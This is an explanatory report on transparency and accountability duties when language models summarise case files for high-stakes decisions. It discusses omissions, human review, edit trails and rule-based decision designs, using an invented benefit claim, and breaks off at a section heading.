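# Transparency and accountability obligations for LLMs used in high-stakes decisions

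## What do transparency and accountability mean when a language model helps decide?

Public bodies, hospitals and banks now use large language models, which are computer systems that generate text, to prepare documents for decisions about individual people. For example, a model summarises an asylum interview, drafts a police report or condenses a medical file, and an official or doctor acts on what it wrote. A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects a person's liberty, health, income, home, work or legal status. Transparency concerns what people can find out about how such a decision was made, and accountability concerns who must answer for it and to whom. Laws impose duties of both kinds, but an organisation can be quite open about its use of a model without being accountable to anyone.

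### How a language model writes, and how it goes wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts before they appear. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) describe the basic model as a general-purpose next-word predictor, which developers adapt to tasks such as summarising through further training or written instructions (prompts).

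A sentence can therefore be fluent but false, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a wrong date on each of three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and the paper proves that even error-free training text leads to errors of this kind. Roughly, the rate at which a model generates false statements is at least twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for that response, so guessing raises its average score.

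Summarising a case is a different task because the answers are in the interview transcript, recording or medical file that the model receives. A hallucination here is a statement that this record does not support. Raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* compared summaries of calls about heart attack patients with the calls themselves. Plain inaccuracies were uncommon, but the summaries several times recorded a drug as given when a doctor had described it as under consideration or ready to give.

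An omission error is a material fact in the source record that the model left out, and doctors seem to encounter these errors more often than invented facts. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries of patients' charts and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned this. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could take in only short files, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems. However, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also found omissions with a newer model. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, summarise 25 hospital stays, and used a detection tool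 to list possible omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the list, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary.

Omissions are also harder to find than unsupported claims. A reader can check each claim in a summary against the record. To find what is missing, as Lin and colleagues point out, the reader has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. Software also has trouble with this. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built 80 pairs of summaries in which one of each pair lacked a particular fact, often a qualification or the reason for a decision. The best existing checker they tried scored 0.64 at telling complete from incomplete summaries, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their own method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but a simpler version fell to about 0.6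 once they discounted the effect of rewording. Some checkers do not check for omissions at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions of one in production use for clinical notes, which tell it not to flag information that the note leaves out.

### An invented benefit claim

The following case is invented. A woman claims a disability benefit. In a recorded telephone interview, she tells a caseworker that she can walk 50 metres "on a good day". The benefit agency runs the transcript through a language model, which summarises it for the file as "Claimant can walk 50 metres." Under the agency's rules, a person who can walk 50 metres on most days gets no mobility payment. The caseworker reads the summary, approves it and refuses the claim.

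The sentence about the 50 metres is a model-generated fact, meaning a statement about a case that a language model wrote and that a decision may rest on. It is hard to call it a hallucination, since the claimant did say that she could walk that far. But the summary left out that she was describing a good day, and the refusal depends on that detail. If she has two good days a week, she qualifies. The missing words would also have prompted the caseworker to ask how many good days she has, which nobody reading the summary has a reason to ask.

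Real benefit rules depend on the same kind of detail. Under guidance from Northern Ireland's Department for Communities, assessors of fluctuating conditions consider whether a difficulty affects the claimant on more than half the days in a twelve-month period. Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims*, a guide to the UK's Personal Independence Payment, gives the example of a man who can walk up to 50 metres with a stick but cannot do it again the same day. An assessor who knew only the distance would be misled about him too.

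In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models to see whether models tend to lose such qualifiers. They looked for broadened claims, such as a finding about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. The odds of such a claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in expert-written summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more common. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, the Claude models among them showed no significant tendency to overgeneralise, and summarising a journal article differs from summarising an interview. Losing "on a good day" is therefore a plausible error, but these figures don't show how often it happens in benefit work.

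The claimant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the system to make decisions, and the company that supplies the system is the provider. The provider may have built on another company's model, which Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe as common. The caseworker is the reviewer, who checks, edits or approves the model's output before anyone uses it. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Even without that bias, the caseworker's approval is nominal review if the caseworker has no time to play the recording or no authority to change the result.

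### Writing the facts, recommending, deciding

In the invented case, the model writes the facts and a person does the rest. A model can also recommend an outcome. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tests systems that propose treatment for stroke patients, and its results suggest that errors in the facts carry over into the recommendation. Even the better of the two designs it compares had a mean hallucination rate of 20.6% and a mean omission rate of 24.5%. In one example case, the model picked out the relevant details, but hallucinated content still led it to the wrong recommendation. Finally, a model can make the decision itself, as it would if the benefit agency let its software issue the refusal without anyone approving it first.

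Even a model that only writes the facts can settle the outcome. The agency's rule has one input, so once "can walk 50 metres" is in the file, the rule leads to a refusal whoever applies it. This is one reason to have a person review and correct the facts before anyone relies on them. A model's recommendation also amounts to a decision if the person approving it never departs from it. The reviewer's actual power to reach a different result is therefore a better guide to the model's influence than the label given to its role.

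### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government that later writers on AI have taken up, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the word's frequent use as a compliment for any organisation that behaves well. Bovens compared the word in that use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum is the body to which it must answer, such as a court, a regulator or an appeal panel. Consequences need only be possible, and they need not be formal penalties. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums because they can be effective in securing redress, even though in many countries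 they cannot impose sanctions.

If the claimant appeals to a tribunal, her appeal is a contestation, meaning a challenge by the affected person to a decision, its facts or its reasons, made to someone able to change it. The tribunal is the forum and the agency is the actor. The agency must first inform the tribunal, and how well it can do that depends on its decision record, which is everything it kept about the case so that others can reconstruct the decision. The most useful part would be an edit trail, which contains the model's saved draft and every later change, including who made it and when. Comparing the edit trail with the recording would show that "on a good day" was in the interview but was already missing from the model's draft when the caseworker opened it. The tribunal can then ask why the caseworker did not check the recording, and it can set the refusal aside. If the agency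 had kept only the approved summary, it would tell the tribunal in good faith, but wrongly, that the claimant had said she could walk 50 metres.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review that applies Bovens's account to language models, lists the affected person as a forum alongside the regulator. This applies Bovens's own test loosely, because the claimant can ask the agency questions but cannot make it answer or change the result unless a tribunal or some other body backs her.

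Identifying the actor can be just as hard. Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" to describe cases where so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Using a language model involves more people. The provider chose the model and perhaps the prompt, the agency decided how long a caseworker gets for each file, and the caseworker clicked "approve". A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, every member alike, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the proportionate approach the most adequate morally. It also needs the fullest records, because the tribunal cannot weigh the caseworker's part against the provider's without knowing which of them caused the words to be lost.

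### Why publication, explanation and liability are not enough

Transparency supplies the information that a forum works with. For Liao and Wortman Vaughan, a system is transparent when the people concerned have an appropriate understanding of it, and they stress that different people need to understand different things. The caseworker needs to know where a summary is likely to fail, while the claimant needs to know what she can challenge. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, instead distinguish two methods, disclosure and explanation. Disclosure lets people see the material itself, as when the agency hands over the transcript and the model's draft. Explanation gives them an account of that material in the agency's or the provider's words. They distrust explanation on its own because the organisation under scrutiny controls the account and outsiders cannot check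 it. They concede that raw documents can be harder to use, but answer that lawyers, journalists and campaign groups can read them on the public's behalf. On either view, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

School inspections show the limits of publication. Inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained in response to the reports, though head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Parents still could not require a school to answer. Similarly, if a benefit agency published the error rate of its summaries, a claimant could learn that some of them drop qualifiers, but she would still have no way to get hers corrected.

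The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that officials can explain a decision without being accountable for it. As Busuioc and colleagues recount, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm (not a language model) to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When people challenged the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". That explanation may have been true, but it gave the families nothing to dispute. A faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the output, would have served them better, but they would still have needed someone with the power to question those factors and reverse the decision.

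A person can also be liable, meaning legally required to pay for harm, without anyone having to explain what happened. In the pilot that Kahl and colleagues studied, one summary confused moderate with severe narrowing of a patient's heart valve. They write that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on such an error. Yet the tool used one fixed prompt, which the vendor supplied to every site. If the mistake had harmed the patient and the physician's insurer had settled the claim, the patient would have received compensation, but neither the vendor nor the hospital would have had to explain why the summary was wrong or whether the next one would be better.

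## Why might human review and correction of the model's facts improve accountability?

An organisation can have a person check and correct what a model wrote before anyone decides a case on the basis of it. Such review may make decisions more accurate. It may also make them easier to account for, and the argument for that has four steps:

1. A reviewer can check a stated fact against the source record, but often cannot check an overall judgement in this way.
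2. The reviewer can correct an error before it does harm.
3. By approving the facts, a named person adopts them, and a forum can question that person about them.
4. The edit trail shows the forum whether an error came from the model, the reviewer or the rule that the organisation applied.

The argument for human review and correction covers only the factual part of a decision. In the invented benefit case, the caseworker can play the recording and hear what the claimant said about walking 50 metres. If the model had written "mobility is not seriously impaired", no single passage would settle whether that was right. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from unemployment insurance in Colorado, in which a worker quits after their hourly pay falls from $35 to $25. Payslips would confirm the figures, but whether the cut was "unreasonable" depends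 on economic conditions, the employer's finances and whether the employer singled that worker out. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) acknowledges that welfare law also contains vague standards and discretionary judgements that formal rules cannot fully capture.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) explains that under English administrative law, judges generally do not ask whether an official reached the right outcome, but the official may not rely on inaccurate facts. A claimant who can show that a recording contradicts her file therefore has a stronger case than one who merely disagrees with the result.

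An appeal can also correct a false fact, but only after the refusal has taken effect. Afane and colleagues recount that in 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused over 20,000 residents of fraud, and many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. Correcting facts before the decision also helps people who would never appeal.

When a named person approves the model's facts, the forum has someone to question. English law lets officials take advice but not delegate a decision entirely. They may need to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output, and an edit is some evidence of that. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, also draws on the American rule that courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, because later reasons may be rationalisations. Facts the caseworker approved before the refusal meet that standard better than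 an account the agency writes for the appeal.

The edit trail then helps to locate the fault. In each row below the agency wrongly refuses the claim, but for a different reason.

| Model's draft | Text the caseworker approved | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| "can walk 50 metres" | "can walk 50 metres" | The model dropped the qualifier and the caseworker missed it |
| "can walk 50 metres on a good day" | "can walk 50 metres" | The caseworker deleted the qualifier |
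| "can walk 50 metres on a good day" | "can walk 50 metres on a good day" | The person or program applying the rule ignored the qualifier |

Few papers argue that human review of model-generated facts improves accountability. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, want people to be able to contest a model's output and correct its mistakes, but their system works with arguments about a claim rather than extracted facts. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also lets users contest the facts the model extracted from a case and the list of facts to extract. *IDEA* (2026) links editing to accountability most directly, though it mainly discusses how much weight each factor should carry.

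*SemTree* (2026) separately stores and versions the questions a decision depends on, the answers for a particular case, and the tree that combines those answers. A reviewer who corrects an answer also copies the passage of the case text that supports the correction. An accountability forum could use these records to tell whether an error came from a wrong fact or a wrong rule. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a paper from a company deploying such a system, also describes keeping the rules outside the model so that people can audit them.

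### What has to hold

The argument depends on five conditions. The decision must depend on the listed facts and on nothing hidden. The reviewer must see the source record, and must have the time, competence and authority to act on it. The system must use the reviewer's edits in the decision, and must save them. These conditions overlap with those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a more general account in which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and fitting intentions.

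Suppose the benefit agency's model also recommends an outcome after processing the whole transcript. The caseworker restores "on a good day", but the model still recommends refusal because the claimant mentioned a holiday, which is not among the listed facts, so the correction makes no difference. Reviewers can look for hidden influences like this by changing a listed fact and checking whether the recommendation changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on money-laundering alerts, uses such tests but cautions that they do not prove a recommendation correct.

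A caseworker who has only the summary is unlikely to notice the mistake in "can walk 50 metres", because the claim is plausible and there is nothing to compare it with. Linking each sentence to its source passage would help, provided that the passage is long enough, because an excerpt that stopped after "50 metres" would appear to confirm the mistake.

A caseworker who has ten minutes for a file can check little of a forty-minute interview, even with access to the recording. Another caseworker may have the time but not know that the rule concerns most days, or may know the rule but need a manager's permission to change the file. In all these situations, approval is review in name only. Better models do not necessarily make review easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that their errors are rarer, and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors.

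An edit can also fail to reach the program that applies the rule. Suppose the caseworker adds the missing words to the summary, but the program reads a separate field, where the model entered "50". The agency refuses the claim although the summary is now correct. A tribunal that saw only the summary and the refusal might conclude that the caseworker had misapplied the rule.

If the system does not save edits, the tribunal cannot tell whether the caseworker missed an error or made it. A saved record can also be false, since a caseworker might tick "checked against the recording" without playing it, and the entry would look the same as an honest one. Brandes argues that checking a record alone cannot establish that it is true, and cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. The tribunal would need evidence from outside the caseworker's control,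 such as the recording itself or a playback log that someone else keeps.

### Editing compared with approving or rejecting

A simpler system would let the caseworker approve or reject the summary but not change it. Suppose one sentence in twenty is wrong. To reject the summary, the caseworker would have to request a new draft, which may contain other errors, or write one by hand. A busy caseworker therefore has a reason to let the error pass. A caseworker who can edit the summary can correct that sentence and keep the other nineteen.

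An edit also gives a forum more information than a rejection does. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a tamper-evident log for business loan decisions that records the prompt, the model's response, the expert's identity and the expert's final decision. If the expert overrules the model, the log shows that they disagreed, but not necessarily about which fact. An edit that adds "on a good day" gives the tribunal a specific statement to compare with the recording. *Glassbox* (2026), a tool that displays a model's reasoning as a map of arguments, shows the previous value after each edit and how far the conclusion moved.

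The number of choices reviewers have may affect how responsible they feel. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions, but the software blocked some of them for some participants, leaving four, two or one. Participants with one action could only take it or reject everything, much like a reviewer who can only approve or reject a summary. After a crash, they felt less responsible and less knowledgeable than the other participants, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions, so one real alternative may be enough.

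Nobody in the experiment edited text, and a person can be responsible without feeling responsible. Participants whom the software left with only one action also made the best decisions, because that action was always correct in the first nine emergencies. Letting reviewers override a machine may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the machine is more reliable than they are.

People do edit AI output when they can. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of novice software engineering students, found that 51% of classifiable interventions changed the AI's output directly and another 28% revised the instructions to the AI. But an edit box can be what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice if nothing typed into it affects the result.

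### Blame without control

A named reviewer is also a convenient person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest operator.

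One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters.

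News coverage of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 similarly concentrated on the pilots. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft failed to recover from a stall. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's recommendation of unsuitable medicines. A caseworker who must approve forty summaries a day could end up in the same position.

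A good record can protect reviewers as well as expose them to blame. Sachan and colleagues intend their log to help shield experts from unjust liability, but the entries they list do not include the expert's workload. To protect the caseworker, the decision record would have to show how long the agency allowed for the file, who set that limit and whether the recording was available. A forum could then apply the test in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which treats blame as unfair if the person could not practically have acted differently or did not adequately understand the situation.

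Elish's counter-example supports this reply. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and blame fell on its manufacturer. Months of inquiries had already traced the fault by the time the accidents became public. An edit trail that records the caseworker's name but not their working conditions would make such a finding less likely, and Elish's objection would then hold.

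### Facts missing from the summary

A caseworker can correct a fact the model has misstated, but a fact it has omitted isn't there to correct. The best remedy is to list the facts the rule requires and mark each one as present or missing. Afane and colleagues tested this approach on 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, more than half of which lacked a fact needed for an answer. Four AI systems had the relevant law and official guidance, but on average they identified only 15% of the incomplete cases and usually decided the others anyway.

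The researchers then divided the work among three instances of a model. One listed the requirements, another marked each as satisfied (with a quotation) or unaddressed, and the last reviewed the result. This system was right on 89% of incomplete cases and 89% of complete ones. With an ordinary prompt, the same model had been right on 8% of the incomplete cases. The system checks that a claim about severity includes a frequency, and a similar check would flag "can walk 50 metres".

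The researchers made the incomplete cases by removing facts cleanly, and models, not caseworkers, went through the checklist. A checklist also can't help find a missing fact that nobody thought to put on it, such as a remark that the claimant's doctor has since stopped the painkillers that let her walk. It doesn't guarantee better review either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), participants saw a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Checklists can reduce omissions, but the caseworker still needs the recording.

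### Errors and bias that the reviewer adds

Reviewers can also make a correct summary worse. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate output because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, show that when a question has two possible answers, revision raises accuracy only if the reviser is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one, where *a* is the share of initial answers that are correct.

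Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about claimants and gets 900 right. If a reviewer corrects half of the 100 wrong answers, overall accuracy improves only if the reviewer also changes fewer than 50 of the 900 right answers, or about one in eighteen. The reviewer must therefore reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. At 99% initial accuracy, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. Tang and Lin tested five language models, and none met this requirement when told that an expert disagreed with its answer. Those results do not apply to human reviewers, who must still meet the same requirement to improve accuracy.

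Bias can enter through true statements as well as false ones. A caseworker who distrusts a claimant might add that she went on holiday in June, which is accurate but irrelevant to the rule. Requiring a supporting passage for every edit, as *SemTree* does, would stop invented additions but not this one. However, an auditor can use the edit trail to compare one caseworker's edits across many claimants and see whether they tend to harm a particular group. A caseworker who writes summaries by hand can be just as biased, but leaves no earlier draft for the auditor to compare them with.

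### Responsibility that nobody takes

Review adds to the problem of many hands because another person shares responsibility for the decision. The caseworker can blame the model's draft, the provider can point to the caseworker's approval, and the agency can say that everyone followed procedure. In the drone experiment, participants with a single action felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the drone's developer more responsible, which suggests that responsibility does not simply pass from one person to another.

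The agency can prevent some of this by deciding in advance who answers for what. It could answer to the claimant for the whole decision and use the edit trail to divide responsibility internally. The provider would answer for recurring errors in the drafts, managers for the time they allow, and caseworkers for their own edits. Dividing responsibility this way requires more than the record of one case. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. They recommend keeping records from the purchase of a system through to the consequences of its decisions, and recording what people actually did instead of relying on written procedures.

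*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) places more trust in correcting the system than in human reviewers, because a court that orders a better algorithm improves every case the system handles, while editing a summary improves only one. But someone must first find out what needs correcting, and reviewers' edits are good evidence of that. If caseworkers keep restoring the phrase "on a good day" to summaries and nobody counts those edits, the provider may never learn that its prompt needs changing, and each new claimant will depend on a caseworker noticing the same omission.

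## Can a system be built so that correcting a fact changes the decision?

A system can guarantee that correcting a fact has a defined effect if a fixed procedure, rather than the language model, turns the facts into a decision. The model may still extract the facts from the file, but it no longer weighs them. Developers have tried written rules, weighted formulas, trees of yes-or-no questions and scored arguments as the procedure. All of these make the effect of changing a fact predictable, but none ensures that the facts are right.

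### Why editing a prompt guarantees nothing

Suppose the benefit agency gives a model its summary of the interview and asks whether to pay. The caseworker corrects the summary and runs the model again. The correction may well change the answer, because the model calculates its output from the whole text. But nothing in the system states whether, or how much, limited walking counts. The answer can also vary between runs on identical text, which is why Freedman and colleagues hold that disputing an output through prompts cannot guarantee the intended result. Switching off the randomness would make the answer repeatable, but the caseworker still could not work out beforehand how an edit would affect it. Asking the model to explain its reasoning doesn't solve this, because its explanation may be wrong.

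In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Staff first use a simple score. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. Patients with 2 points or more go to the cardiologist. One patient has 1.5 points before the troponin result arrives. A nurse then changes that entry, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient is referred. The clinic later adds a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

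That clinic is imaginary, but *IDEA* measured something similar in three sizes of Qwen-3, an open model. The researchers asked the models to rate the chances of an outcome in hypothetical cases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They compared 7,680 pairs in which one case was better on at least one factor and worse on none. In 12.4% of pairs, the model gave the better case the lower rating. Telling the models to ignore a factor reduced its influence by only 6% to 43%. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may respond more sensibly, but a claimant still could not learn from a good average what correcting her own file would do.

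### Fixed rules

Suppose the agency now awards the benefit by points, and a claim needs 8 to succeed. Needing help with washing scores 4, and limited walking on most days scores 6. The woman in the invented case needs help with washing. The model extracts the two facts from her interview, and a short program adds up the points.

| Fact | Entry based on the wrong summary | Points | Corrected entry | Points |
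|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help with washing | Yes | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Walking limited on most days | No | 0 | Yes | 6 |
| Total | | 4 | | 10 |
| Decision | | Refusal | | Award |

Once the caseworker has established that the woman has only two good days a week, correcting the entry adds 6 points, as anyone who knows the rules could have predicted. The same correction would not change the decision for every claimant. A claimant who can wash without help would go from 0 points to 6, and the agency would still refuse her claim. She could at least see that she was 2 points short and look for other facts that would add points.

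Neither "Yes" nor "No" is supported until someone asks about the other days. Like the checklist that Afane and colleagues tested, the form therefore needs a third entry, "not established", so that the program can stop and request the missing fact.

Real rules often contain exceptions to exceptions, which Simpson and colleagues studied in a July 2026 paper. All three authors are from Aethis, which develops the system they tested and is piloting it in UK immigration work, where solicitors make the decisions. They have a commercial interest in the result, although they have published their test cases and code. In their system, a language model reads the law and drafts rules as code, which must pass test cases written by experts. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then applies the rules to each applicant's facts without using a language model.

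One test uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if the following is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused this applicant on all three attempts.

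The full benchmark had 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concerned two requirements for British citizenship, 68 the spacecraft law, and 58 a construction insurance policy modelled on London market wording. The researchers tested eight language models, though not all of them in every area. The models and the solver received the same legal text and the same facts, already entered in labelled fields, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can extract the facts itself. The solver got all 225 scenarios right, but the researchers took the correct answers from the same rules that it was running. Its score therefore confirms only that it follows those rules, and does not show whether they state the law correctly.

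In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered all of them correctly. Claude's seven errors were all wrongful refusals, and it was wrong again every time when given each of those scenarios ten more times. A prompt telling it to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

When the researchers repeated the original test in April, with the same prompt and the same model name, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On the insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 rose from 56 to all 58. The strongest models had nearly matched the solver, so accuracy alone is no longer much of a reason to prefer fixed rules, and reproducibility is a better one. If an applicant had appealed in April against a refusal in March, rerunning the language model might have produced an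 approval, with no record of what had changed. The solver would have given the same answer in both months.

A separate test came closer to real use, because a model first had to extract the facts from a written description. On 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined with the solver was right 94.8% of the time, more often than any of three language models working alone. The advantage was clearest on some rules with several parts, such as the American hearsay rule, where the combination got 45 of 47 questions right and the models alone got 35 to 40. On six tasks the researchers picked at random, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

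### Weighted factors

Fixed rules suit decisions for which the law sets the weight of each fact, but no statute sets how much weight a lender should give a steady job. Concept bottleneck models were designed for this kind of problem. Their first stage turns the input into a short list of readable concepts, such as "stable employment", and their second stage predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. If a person corrects a concept, the second stage recalculates the prediction.

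*IDEA* (April 2026) applies this approach to language models. It splits the probability of an outcome into two parts:

P(outcome | case) = Σ P(outcome | factors) × P(factors | case)

The sum covers every possible combination of factor values. The first term is the decision model, which gives the chance of approval for an applicant with a particular combination. The second is factor inference, which gives the chance that this applicant has that combination. If the file establishes the value of every factor, only one combination is possible, and the decision model alone gives the chance of approval. The formula assumes that nothing outside the list of factors affects the decision.

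Each factor *f* is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. The decision model adds up their weights:

*z* = α + Σ β<sub>j</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub> + Σ γ<sub>ij</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>

P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here α is the starting value, β is the weight of a single factor, and γ is an extra weight that applies when two factors are both favourable. The second line converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In one set of credit weights the researchers report, stable employment adds 1.82, and having acceptable debt as well adds a further 0.62. Suppose an applicant with acceptable debt has a 30% chance of approval because the model wrongly classified her job as unstable. Ignoring any other combined effects, correcting that entry adds 2.44 to *z* and raises her chance to about 83%.

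The weights come from the language model's judgements about hypothetical cases, not from records of who repaid their loans. The model first describes 20 situations that would lead to an outcome, and the software condenses these into a list of factors. The software then prompts the model to rate how likely the outcome is under each of up to 256 combinations of factors. The model gives these ratings in words because, according to the researchers, it is more consistent with words than with exact numbers.

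Fitting the weights requires numbers, but nobody knows in advance what number "likely" stands for. The software therefore starts with values from psychological research and alternates between two steps. First, it estimates the probability for each combination by averaging the formula's current prediction with the current value of the model's word. Then it adjusts the weights and the word values to fit those estimates better. This method, called expectation-maximisation, usually settles within 15 to 30 rounds here.

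For a new case, the model marks each factor as favourable, unfavourable or undetermined. It fills in the undetermined ones with 50 sets of plausible guesses, and the software averages the results. Averaging may be reasonable for a forecast, but a benefit agency should ask the claimant about the undetermined factors instead.

With the largest Qwen-3 model tested, the method averaged 78.6% accuracy across five datasets, which covered share prices, German loan applicants and everyday reasoning. The same model reasoning step by step averaged 67.7%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.9%. The method was wrong about almost one in three loan applicants (68.9% accuracy), so a system that responds to corrections as designed can still make poor decisions.

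The researchers also edited the weights. In a loan example, they removed credit history by setting its weight to zero, and the applicant's chance of approval rose from 21.6% to 52.3%. The arithmetic guarantees that a factor with zero weight has no influence, but whether such edits improve decisions has to be tested. Experts reviewed 100 wrong decisions and corrected 38 of them by removing or adding factors. Giving equivalent advice in words to a model that reasoned step by step corrected 12. Because the sample included only wrong decisions, the study could not show how many correct decisions the same edits would have made wrong.

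With the largest Qwen-3 model, 31.6% of the method's errors came from misread factors, 25.6% from the handling of undetermined factors, and 42.8% from the decision formula. This suggests that a reviewer who corrected every entry and filled every gap would still leave over two-fifths of the errors uncorrected.

### Trees of questions

*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a decision tree. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a patient is coughing up blood, and the answer determines the next question. After about three questions, the case reaches an endpoint, which gives the most common outcome among the training examples that ended there.

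The software finds the questions by trial and error. It starts with a generic question, sorts labelled examples by the model's answers and measures how mixed the outcomes are in each of the two groups. The measure, Gini impurity, is 0 when everyone in a group has the same outcome and 0.5 when it is split evenly between two. A language model then compares the correctly and incorrectly sorted examples and suggests a better question. After up to 20 rounds, the software keeps the question that gave the least mixed groups and moves on to the next branch.

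On descriptions of possible tuberculosis patients, the best version averaged 72.8% accuracy across four small models, compared with 62.3% when the same models reasoned freely. An older method that builds rules from word frequencies reached 80.2%, but it produces rules such as "nasal ≤ 0.238", which a patient would struggle to challenge.

Correcting an answer in a decision tree sends the case down the other branch, which may have different questions and may still lead to the same outcome. Correcting a fact that isn't covered by any question on the path has no effect, so a patient could prove that a symptom was recorded wrongly without changing the decision.

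### Scored arguments

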